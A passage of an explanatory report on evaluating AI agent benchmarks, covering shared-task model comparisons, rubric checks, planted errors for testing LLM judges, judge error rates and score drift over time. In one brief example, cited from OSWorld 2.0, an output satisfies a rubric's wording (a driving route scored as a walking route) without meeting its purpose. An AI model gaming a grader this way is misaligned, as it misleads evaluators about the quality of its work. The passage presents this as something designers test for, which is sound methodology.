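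When results are missing, some benchmarks already compare models only on tasks for which every compared model has a result. *AgentTime* (2026) averages only the combinations of task and time limit for which all three of its agents have a grade. Benchek and colleagues test the difference between each pair of models on the 156 to 160 tasks for which both have complete runs. The same method works for secondary quality if the comparison includes only tasks that every compared model got correct.

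Comparing models in pairs also keeps the set of shared tasks from becoming too small. If nine models each passed half the tasks independently, all nine would pass only 0.2% of the tasks, but any two would both pass a quarter of them. However, each pair shares different tasks, so A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Shared tasks also tend to be easy, so the comparison is weak evidence of quality on hard ones. If models attempt each task several times, the benchmark should average the scores of the passing attempts within each task before averaging across tasks. Otherwise, the tasks a model passes most often will get the most weight in its average.

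### Checks before adopting a rubric

To test a rubric, the designer can take a correct but plain answer to each task, write a second version that gets the core fact wrong but meets every secondary criterion, and score both. If the wrong version scores higher on any task, the rubric isn't ready to use.

Errors planted to test a judge should be subtle, because obvious ones make the judge look better than it is. Huang and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in agents' work, such as changing a price or slightly altering a name. Their full judge, which checks claims against the cited pages, caught 90.7% of the faults. Two simpler judges did worse on the subtle ones. The designer should also look for outputs that meet the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. In an example from the OSWorld 2.0 paper, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route can earn full credit if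 the scorer checks only the places along the way.

The next check is to delete the key content from a good output and see how much the score falls. In the purchasing manager's rubric, removing the price difference from a perfect answer should lower the score from 10 points to 3 under conditional credit. If the judge still passes the core criterion, the problem is the criterion's wording or the judge. If the judge fails it but the score hardly falls, as can happen under addition, the problem is the weights or the combining rule. The test only works on outputs that meet the core criterion, because other outputs have no core credit to lose.

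Finally, the designer should measure how often the gate accepts outputs that should fail and rejects outputs that should pass. Benchek and colleagues had three experts label 1,687 verdicts. Their judge wrongly accepted 28 of 867 unmet criteria (3.2%) and wrongly rejected 21 of 820 met ones (2.6%). If errors were independent, a 2.6% wrong-rejection rate would still cause a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria to fail at least one about 30% of the time. The published full-completion rates may therefore be somewhat too low.

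The error rates can also differ between models. Benchek and colleagues' figures imply that their judge credited GPT-5.6 Sol with about 5% more criteria than the experts did, and the other two models tested with slightly fewer, though they conclude that the judge doesn't inflate any model's results. If that difference held for the whole benchmark, it would add about 2.5 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, twice the gap between its score and Muse Spark 1.1's. The test covered only 40 outputs per model, so part of the difference may be chance.

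Small samples can also make a gate look safer than it is. If a judge rejects none of 100 correct outputs, its false rejection rate could still be as high as about 3%. And a lenient judge can raise every score without an obvious sign of trouble. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, one judge gave an average rubric score of 0.83 where human annotators gave 0.70.

Gates that depend on current facts need to be rechecked later. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs against live web pages, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% in 30 days, as prices, availability and other details changed. Two models judged a month apart can therefore get different scores for equally good work, so a benchmark with such gates should judge them at the same time.
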